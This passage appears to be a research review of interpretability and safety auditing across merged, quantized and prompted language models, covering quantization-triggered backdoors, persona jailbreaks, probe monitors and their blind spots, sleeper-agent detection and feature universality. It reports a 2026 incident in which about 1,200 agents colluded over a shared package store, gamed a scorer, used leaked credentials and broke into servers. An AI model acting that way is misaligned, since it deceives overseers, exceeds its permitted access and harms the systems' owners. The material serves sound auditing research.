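Guessing among four levels would give about 25% accuracy, so the merged models' accuracy of below 13% suggests that they often refused instead of naming a level. They may still recognize harm internally, which a probe for harmfulness could test.

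The merges still needed roughly half to two thirds of the attention heads that the harm-rating model needed, and they also needed four to eight heads that neither parent had needed. So a list of one parent's important heads is a poor guide to which heads the merge needs, although the search can have more than one valid set of necessary heads as its answer.

The traits a merged model keeps also depend on the merging method. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, merged a safety fine-tune of Qwen 3.5 4B with four other fine-tunes, for mathematics, code, instruction following and languages. Models merged by simple averaging refused at most 25.5% of harmful requests, while TIES reached 68.5%. But TIES doesn't preserve every trait better, since it removed misalignment faster than simple averaging did in Zhou and Rodolà's experiments.

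Some developers merge a chat model with the base model it was trained from to make its confidence more accurate. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that merging lowered scores on a toxicity test to about the base model's level, while hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base, which is already public. That conclusion isn't justified, because a merged model could follow instructions better than the base while refusing less than the chat model.

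### Why a merge has no single base for comparison

Methods that detect installed behavior subtract a reference model from the suspect one. A fine-tune has an obvious reference, but a merge has at least three. In an equal merge of A and B, the differences in weights are

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_A + \tau_B), \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_B - \tau_A)$$

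Subtracting the shared base from the merged model leaves the changes from both parents mixed together. Subtracting parent A instead leaves half of what parent B learned minus half of what A learned. A trait that both parents learned equally is the kind most likely to survive the merge, but it cancels out when A is subtracted. The parents of public merges are often merges themselves, which adds more models that could serve as the reference.

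An auditor can therefore look for unusual behavior in a merge by comparing it with the shared base, then trace that behavior to its source by checking the parents. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one parent describes the merge only if the other parents share the audited behavior. Clean audits of all the parents are more reassuring, but they don't show whether the merge still refuses the requests its parents refused.

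### The audited version and the deployed version

Developers usually evaluate a model at full precision, but many users run a quantized copy that someone else made. That copy can behave differently even if nobody intended it to. Zhou, Cao and colleagues cite research in which quantization restored knowledge that a model had been trained to forget. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) show that someone can also deliberately create a behavior that is absent at full precision and appears after quantization. They conclude that safety checks must include the final deployed version.

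Auditors should name the exact file their audit covers and repeat the behavioral tests on each quantized, pruned or merged version that people will use. Passing the tests at 8 bits doesn't show that a 4-bit copy would pass, and even two 4-bit copies can differ because their formats can round the same weights differently.

The original audit still saves work because it supplies the test prompts, the probes and a list of features to recheck. Since these operations require no training, an auditor who has the original models and the exact recipe can rebuild the derivative and compare it with the published file. A match shows that the uploader made no other changes, but the auditor still has to test how the file behaves.

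## What prompts, tools and multi-agent setups change when the weights stay fixed

Many products add only a system prompt, tools and some code to an unmodified model. The product's weights are the same as the original's, so every probe or sparse autoencoder built on the model runs on the same network in the product.

A product can behave very differently from the model researchers studied, even if the weights are the same. A model's activations depend on its input as well as its weights, so a new prompt can trigger computation that nobody has examined. In that case, the description of the model was incomplete, and testing the model on more inputs could have corrected the description. The surrounding code also determines what an output does. A line of text with an account number and an amount is harmless in a chat window but moves money if a program passes it to a bank. Even a perfect description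 of the model would leave out that effect, because it depends on the program.

### One task, several circuits

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many prompts, which can hide differences between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits one prompt at a time. In their main task, models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

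An attention head decides how strongly token d should read from token s by computing a score:

$$A_{ds} = x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream vectors at the two tokens, and Ω is a matrix belonging to the head. The sum splits Ω into channels, each with its own directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ and strength $\sigma_k$. The method calculates each earlier component's contribution through each channel, then removes the largest contributions until the head stops attending to s. The removed contributions are the signals the head relied on. The method then repeats this process for the components that sent those signals.

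The circuits clustered by the order of the names in GPT-2 Small and by small changes in wording in Pythia-160M. The same heads received different signals in different clusters, so the models had several ways of finding the right name. Across languages, the models also reused components but often passed language-specific signals between them. A list of components may therefore still apply to a new prompt format even when the explanation of their roles does not.

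Some mechanisms are more general. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes attention heads that are active and produce the same output whether a prompt explains a task or only gives examples of it. The largest model Franco and colleagues studied was Gemma-2 2B, so it is unclear how sensitive the circuits of large models are to wording.

### How roles move a model's activations

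System prompts often give the model a role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured what this does inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. They then averaged the activations over the answers and subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant:

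$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

An activation's position along this direction, the Assistant Axis, shows how close the model is to its usual character. Steering two base models toward the assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants. Someone who studied only the base model could therefore have found something like this axis, but could not have known where a particular prompt would put the chat model on it.

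Ordinary conversations also move models along the axis. The researchers had other language models play the user in 100 conversations per topic. Help with coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them far from it without any jailbreak. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Much of the apparent drift may therefore be a response to messages that become more personal over time.

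Models far from the assistant end are more likely to give harmful answers. The researchers had each model answer a harmless question in a role and then asked it a harmful one. The first answer's position correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for 15–27% of the variation. The role also matters. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon give more harmful answers.

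Jailbreak prompts had a much larger effect. Without them, the three models gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of harmful questions. With a system prompt that assigned a suitable persona, the rate was 65–89%. The conclusion that a model is nearly always harmless would therefore hold for the questions alone, but not for the same weights with such a system prompt.

The developer of a product can limit such shifts by changing the activations while the model runs. Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ along the axis:

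$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

The method raises any activation below the minimum to that minimum and leaves the others unchanged. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their combined benchmark scores. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts is probably somewhat smaller.

### Behavior stored in the prompt's states

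A prompt affects a transformer's answer through the KV cache. For every token the model reads, each layer saves two vectors there, a key and a value. When the model writes its answer, attention gets information about earlier tokens only from these vectors.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested whether fine-tuned behavior arises while a model reads the prompt or while it writes the answer. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with adapters, on 12 tasks each. They had the fine-tuned model read the prompt, then gave its cache to the original model, which wrote the answer. They also did the reverse.

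| What fine-tuning taught | Original model, using the fine-tune's cache | Fine-tune, using the original's cache |
|---|---|---|
| conventions, such as answering in German or refusing everything | mostly shows the behavior | mostly loses it |
| dispositions, such as misalignment | often shows it, at a lower rate | mostly loses it |
| capabilities, such as extracting records as JSON | mostly does not gain it | mostly keeps it |

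For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. On its own, the original model gave none, but it gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout, including for the words of the answer.

When Loos and Eberle swapped the cache one token at a time, most of the change came from a few positions in the system prompt and the chat template, and the user's text usually made little difference. The important tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning could reliably store a behavior there. Laubrock similarly found that, from the middle layers upward, the states after a text determined how a model judged it.

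For conventions and dispositions, this kind of fine-tuning therefore works much like a hidden prompt. The original weights can produce the behavior when given the right stored states, so an auditor can't rule out that behavior by confirming that the weights are unchanged. The result may not hold for heavier training, because the fine-tuned models' behavior depended less on the cache after full fine-tuning or at higher learning rates.

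Some serving software saves computing power by sharing one cache between several fine-tunes of a model. Loos and Eberle point out that this could suppress misalignment, but they cite work by Lin and colleagues in which it removed intended safety behavior. A fine-tune's safety may therefore depend on whether the server shares its cache.

A model's internal states can resemble a persona's without the model acting like that persona. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression* (2026) reports that replacing the key-value cache in the middle layers transferred a persona's typical wording. Replacing it in all layers brought the activations closer to the persona's but made the text more repetitive.

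### A truth probe that reverses

A direction can also change its meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers. Some training examples told the model that it was "opposite day", so that the probe would not simply learn which answer the prompt called for. They measured how well the probe worked with a margin:

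$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

where φ is the probe's score, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the correct and incorrect answers to question $q_i$. A negative margin means that the probe tends to score incorrect answers higher.

The researchers then gave the model prewritten conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it praises the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for basic science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect.

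The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero after the chakra conversation. This result is more convincing than the one about consciousness, because the correct answers about a model's consciousness are debatable.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversal to role-play rather than a change in the model's underlying knowledge. Under either explanation, a lie detector based on this probe would classify false claims that fit the role as true. The main experiments covered only a few conversations and one model. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so tests on small models may miss it.

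### Monitors in very long prompts

Google DeepMind ran into a different problem when it developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made these long prompts by adding large amounts of code before or after a short request.

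| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| attention, weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| attention, highest average in a ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

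Averaging explains most of the failure. Suppose each of an attack's 500 tokens scores 10 and every other token scores −1. With 100 other tokens the average is 8.2, but with 899,500 it is −0.99, and the probe misses the attack. The second linear probe was trained the same way as the first, but its final score is the highest value of a moving average. It caught nearly all the long attacks, so the model still represented them clearly. Its many false alarms are unsurprising, since a longer prompt contains more harmless passages that might score high.

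Averaging within short windows solved most of the problem without training on long prompts, which was 22 times as expensive. The results informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. But the windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

### Monitors for agents

An agent's record is harder to monitor than a short request surrounded by code, because the agent acts over many steps and can mislead the user about them. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on simpler material work on such records. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, mostly artificial. In half of them, the model says something it should know is false, usually because the statement contradicts an earlier part of the transcript.

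They tested the probes on agents doing ordinary tasks. Some of the agents also had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". Their best probe recognized steps that served the side task with an AUC of 0.987. The best monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and cost far more to run. On a second set of tasks, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976.

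So a probe trained on one kind of text can work on a very different kind. Its accuracy rose with the amount of training data, which suggests that some earlier failures came from narrow training sets. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on only two kinds of context, so testing the new probes on their conversations would be useful. However, on the second set of tasks, the question had to mention a hidden side task, because more general questions caused false alarms in long runs. The prompt also told these agents to misbehave, and prompted misbehavior may be easier to detect than a plan the model forms itself.

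### Refusing in chat, acting with tools

The same model can refuse a request in conversation and carry it out when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appeared as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools and added pressure. For example, the tools could change a student's grade or retrieve a patient's record. A program with 20 fixed rules decided whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it skipped a required approval.

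The main measure counts only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Δ with tools | Δ with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
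| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen's refusals in chat were a poor guide to what it would do with tools. Judging from the totals, it made an unsafe call for about 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and 62% of those it had not. Llama's refusals were more informative, with corresponding figures of 23% and 48%. Command R looks safest mostly because it rarely used tools. It made a call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

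Differences in wording may explain part of the effect, because the versions with tools also name specific tools. The system prompt made a large difference too. With explicit safety rules, Δ was 3% in Gemma and 39% in Qwen, compared with 25% and 63% with a neutral prompt.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts, and activations along it were lower with tools in four of the five models. Low values predicted unsafe calls in all five, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. But restoring the chat value prevented only 13–34% of unsafe calls in four models. In Gemma it prevented 90%, nearly always by stopping the model from calling any tool. It's also doubtful that the direction represents refusal, because deleting it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat. A probe along this direction could help warn of unsafe calls,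 but the direction doesn't explain the gap.

A model may refuse a forbidden request in words while carrying it out with a tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found such cases in all six models they tested, and 219 remained even with safety instructions in the system prompt. Someone who read only the text would count each of these as a successful refusal.

The effect of an unsafe call depends on the program that receives it. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the calls had no effect because no program executed them. A hospital's software might reject a records request that lacks an approval number, or it might not check for one. Interpretability research can help predict the call, but finding out whether it would succeed requires inspecting the software.

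### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how much can depend on facts outside a model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents. A researcher from Redwood Research took part in the investigation.

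OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but all of them could install software from the same internal package store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On July 8, one agent began leaving messages in the store, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board.

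The agents mostly looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. One took on a coordinating role and gave out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. On July 10, an agent posted working login credentials for Hugging Face that it had found on the internet. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task.

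About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. An account of a single instance of either model would have left out most of what made the attack possible:

- The package store did not keep its users' activity separate.
- An estimated 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as specified.
- Many agents were running at the same time, and some had the same task.
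- The agents received requests and stolen credentials from each other.
- OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

Other relevant facts do concern the model. The agents tended to look for a way to cheat when their task was impossible, and to help other agents that asked. Researchers could test a single copy of the model for both tendencies by giving it an impossible task and made-up messages from other agents. One OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped each other, but METR did not investigate this.

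Some details of the reconstruction are uncertain. The records were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them and found that it made errors and sometimes described the agents' behavior too charitably.

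## Whether separately trained base models share features and circuits

Findings about a base model can carry over to its descendants because the descendants start from its weights. Separately trained base models don't have this shared starting point. Llama, Gemma and Qwen come from different companies, and even two sizes of one family have weight matrices of different shapes. If separately trained models still learn the same features and circuits, researchers could study one base model thoroughly and reuse most of the results. Otherwise, they have to study each base model separately, and Alibaba alone has released hundreds of open models.

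### Weak and strong universality

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, an idea known as universality. In its weak form, two models have similar features after a change of coordinates. If $h^A$ and $h^B$ are the activations of models A and B on the same token, there should be a matrix P and a vector b for which

$$h^B \approx P h^A + b$$

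holds on nearly all text. In the strong form, every feature in one model has a counterpart in the other, and the counterparts work together in the same circuits. Weak universality is enough to reuse a probe, once someone has found P and b. Reusing an account of how a model performs a task requires something closer to the strong form.

Early results fit the weak form better. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as permutations. They concluded that the networks all learned the same general algorithm but differed in their exact circuits. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed and found that just 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that responded to the same inputs. This is compatible with weak universality, because a change of coordinates can spread one model's neuron over many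 neurons in another.

### Pairing features that are active on the same words

SAE features are easier to compare than neurons, but two SAEs list their features in different orders and use different coordinates. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, dealt with both problems:

1. Run both models on the same text, and pair each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it most.
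2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five strongest tokens have no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features share a partner.
3. Measure whether the paired features' decoder vectors are arranged similarly in the two models.
4. Repeat the measurement with random pairings.

SVCCA and RSA measure the similarity of two models' features in different ways. SVCCA reduces each model's set of feature vectors to its main directions, then averages the correlations between the best-matching combinations of them. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA correlates the distances between features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairings scored almost zero. A pure rotation would preserve all distances, so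 the low RSA score suggests that the two spaces are also stretched differently, or that many feature pairs match only roughly.

Some groups of features matched better than others. Between Pythia 70M and 160M, SVCCA was 0.83 for features about emotions and 0.72 for features about countries, compared with about 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, the country features matched no better than chance could explain, but there were only 21 of them. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) also reports uneven matches between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features about countries and people together scored 0.03, below the average for shuffled pairs, while features about nature and people together scored 0.63. These two scores come from different pairs of layers, which may explain part of the difference.

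The main limitation is that the high scores apply only to the 10–30% of feature pairs that passed Lan and colleagues' filters. These features were chosen because they respond to the same words. The models in each comparison also had the same tokenizer and developer, so the results provide little evidence about whether Llama and Qwen have similar features.

### Moving tools between models of different sizes

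Another way to test weak universality is to fit P and b and see what the resulting map can be used for. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. They trained the maps on web text to predict one model's activations from the other's, and penalized them for failing to undo each other.

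A map was tested by using it to stitch the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other. The table shows the loss on web text, where lower is better.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

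The combined models can still predict text, but none beats the smaller model alone. Gemma 2 9B typically assigns the right token about 60% less probability when it continues from the 2B model's converted activations than when it uses its own. The map loses little information, since converting the 2B model's activations to the 9B format and back raised the 2B model's loss only from 2.52 to 2.53. The 9B model's upper layers probably depend on information that the smaller model never computed, or that no affine map can convert into the form they use.

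The same maps can transfer an SAE from the smaller model to the larger one. The larger model's activation goes through the downward map, then the smaller model's SAE, then the upward map. In the Gemma pair, the share of variance the SAE missed rose from 0.21 to 0.42. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because activations have 2,304 dimensions in the 2B model and 3,584 in the 9B model, and the transferred features can't vary along the other 1,280.

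The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for further training. For Pythia 160M, Chen and colleagues reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less compute than when they started from random weights. This saving is net of the compute used to fit the map, but it assumes that the smaller model already has an SAE. For small dictionaries, fitting the map takes more compute than it saves.

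Probes transferred better. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia 70M and applied to converted activations from Pythia 160M was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia 160M itself. After transfer, steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

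### Which features transfer badly

Chen and colleagues tested which features transfer by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a GPT-2 feature structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was active on only some. A feature that responds to the last comma in a list, for instance, is structural. They then checked whether each feature had the same influence on next-token predictions in both models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

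The researchers suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for more specific concepts. That would be a problem for safety research, because a feature for deception or a particular weapon is semantic. A good average score for a map therefore gives little assurance about the one feature an auditor needs.

There is much less evidence about circuits. One GPT-2 small feature makes a later attention head focus on the first token, which effectively switches the head off. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature switched off a head there too, but the researchers also observed the opposite effect. Subliminal learning depends on a shared base model, which is further evidence against the strong form because it suggests that the same concept has different side effects in different models.

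### Two dictionaries for one model

Any comparison of SAE features between models depends on how consistently SAEs find the same features in a single model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features one-to-one with the highest total similarity, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

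In an SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared, compared with only 30% in one with 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs increases the share of features that have a match, but slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in the other eight.

Many unmatched features are hard to interpret, but some are clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. A researcher who trains a single SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features.

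The overlap was higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for the newer TopK type, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap with smaller L1 dictionaries. It rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma 2 collection started from the same random seed, so matches between SAEs of the same shape in that collection may come partly from their starting weights. This matters less when comparing the 2B and 9B models, whose feature vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

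### How well random dictionaries do

SAEs can also score well without finding a model's real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

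On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared trained SAEs with versions that they had partly fixed at random values. These are the study's main comparisons:

| Test | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| accuracy of automatic feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| recognizing a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

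These baselines are less random than they sound. The scores for variance and editing come from a version whose feature directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. Suppose that r is a feature's starting direction and t is the direction of a real concept at right angles to it, both of length 1. The vector

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

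satisfies the rule and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This baseline can therefore learn a great deal.

When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on editing, but it still recognized concepts as well as a trained SAE, at 0.70. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not as proof that SAEs don't work, and the scores of the fully fixed versions support that reading.

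### Why overlap between models is hard to interpret

The feature overlap between SAEs trained on two different base models is informative only when compared with the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same base, measured in the same way. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on Llama and one on Qwen and finds counterparts for 20% of the features. If two SAEs trained on Llama share only 30%, most of the mismatch could come from the SAEs rather than from real differences between the models.

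The 20% of features that match are not conclusive evidence of shared computation either. Both models process the same text, which has a lot of structure of its own. Even a partly random dictionary can contain a feature that responds to expressions about deadlines, because those expressions look alike in the input. Features in two models may therefore be active on the same words but play different roles in the models' computation. Comparing the matches with random pairings doesn't rule this out, because random pairings combine features that respond to unrelated words. A random dictionary or an untrained model would be a stricter control.

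Chen and colleagues' experiments with probes and combined models avoid most of these problems, because neither method requires an SAE. They are the best evidence here for weak universality, although they cover only models from the same family.

Developers could also avoid the matching problem by choosing the concepts before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model trained around a fixed library of more than 33,000 concepts, each with its own direction that contributes directly to the output. If several developers used the same library, they would know which features correspond. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. However, part of its output comes from a channel for information outside the library, and models with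 the same concepts could still have different circuits. The approach also can't help with base models that already exist.

### Features found in only one model

To find what one model has and another lacks, Jiralerspong and Bricken modified the standard crosscoder, which tends to favor features that both models share. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into a set S of shared features and sets $I_A$ and $I_B$ reserved for each model. The reconstructions are

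$$\tilde h^A = \sum_{j \in S \cup I_A} f_j\, d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \tilde h^B = \sum_{j \in S \cup I_B} f_j\, d_j^B + b^B$$

A feature in $I_A$ can't be used to reconstruct model B's activations, so training doesn't push it to become shared. In tests with artificial data, this design found more of the truly exclusive features than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives.

The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B using a dictionary of 131,072 features, with 5% of the features reserved for each model. Because the models split text into different tokens, the researchers first had to align matching stretches of text.

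The shared features gave some evidence of universality across models from different companies. The researchers took a direction for sycophancy from Llama, found the shared features closest to it, and averaged those features' Qwen vectors. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. This worked even though no single feature in the dictionary closely matched the original direction (none had a cosine above 0.38 with it).

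One of the features found only in Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it produced pro-government statements. More specific features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to other countries. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect.

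To check whether these features were exclusive to one model, the researchers converted each one with a separately fitted linear map and used the result to steer the other model. A language model then rated how similar the effects were in the two models. All the political features got the highest score for exclusivity. The other model therefore has no matching direction that a linear map can find, though it may still contain information about the subject and produce text expressing the same view by other means.

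Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, the American feature in four, and the more specific Chinese features in only two or three. Most of the features exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, so an auditor would have to sort through many candidates.

In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the researchers found an unexpected feature for refusing copyright requests. They also found a Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model. Anthropic treats this as confirmation that the method finds similar behavior in different models. But as its name indicates, the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3 8B, so it may have inherited the feature from the same base.

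These results can't establish how much two base models share. The researchers chose how many features to count as exclusive, so that number doesn't measure how much the models differ. All four models had also been through post-training, and the political features may come from that stage. Running the same comparison on the base versions of Llama and Qwen would help show whether they do.

### The same recipe on several bases

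Even if a probe made for one base model can't be used on another, the method for making it might still work. In 2024, Anthropic researchers Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this on sleeper agents, models that misbehave only when a trigger is present. They gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no", and used the difference between the activations at the final token as the probe's direction. On coding questions, this direction separated prompts that would trigger the bad behavior from those that wouldn't with an AUC of 99.3%, although neither text mentions the trigger or code.

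The method worked for sleeper agents built on several base models, with different triggers and ways of installing the behavior. The researchers fitted a new direction for each model, so the method could work across models without any one direction carrying over. On Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the direction separated nothing, as it should.

This may have been an easy case. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3%, and the researchers suspect that installing the behavior made the difference between the two kinds of prompt unusually prominent. In newer work on a related problem, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned lie detectors on lies told by open models, but in situations unlike the training data, these detectors barely beat models that were simply prompted to spot lies.

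If a recipe for finding a direction needs only two short texts, refitting it for a new base model takes almost no effort, and there is little reason to transfer the old direction through an affine map. Most of the work is checking that the new direction detects what it should. For hidden behavior, that check requires a model organism on the new base, because otherwise there is no known case to test it on.
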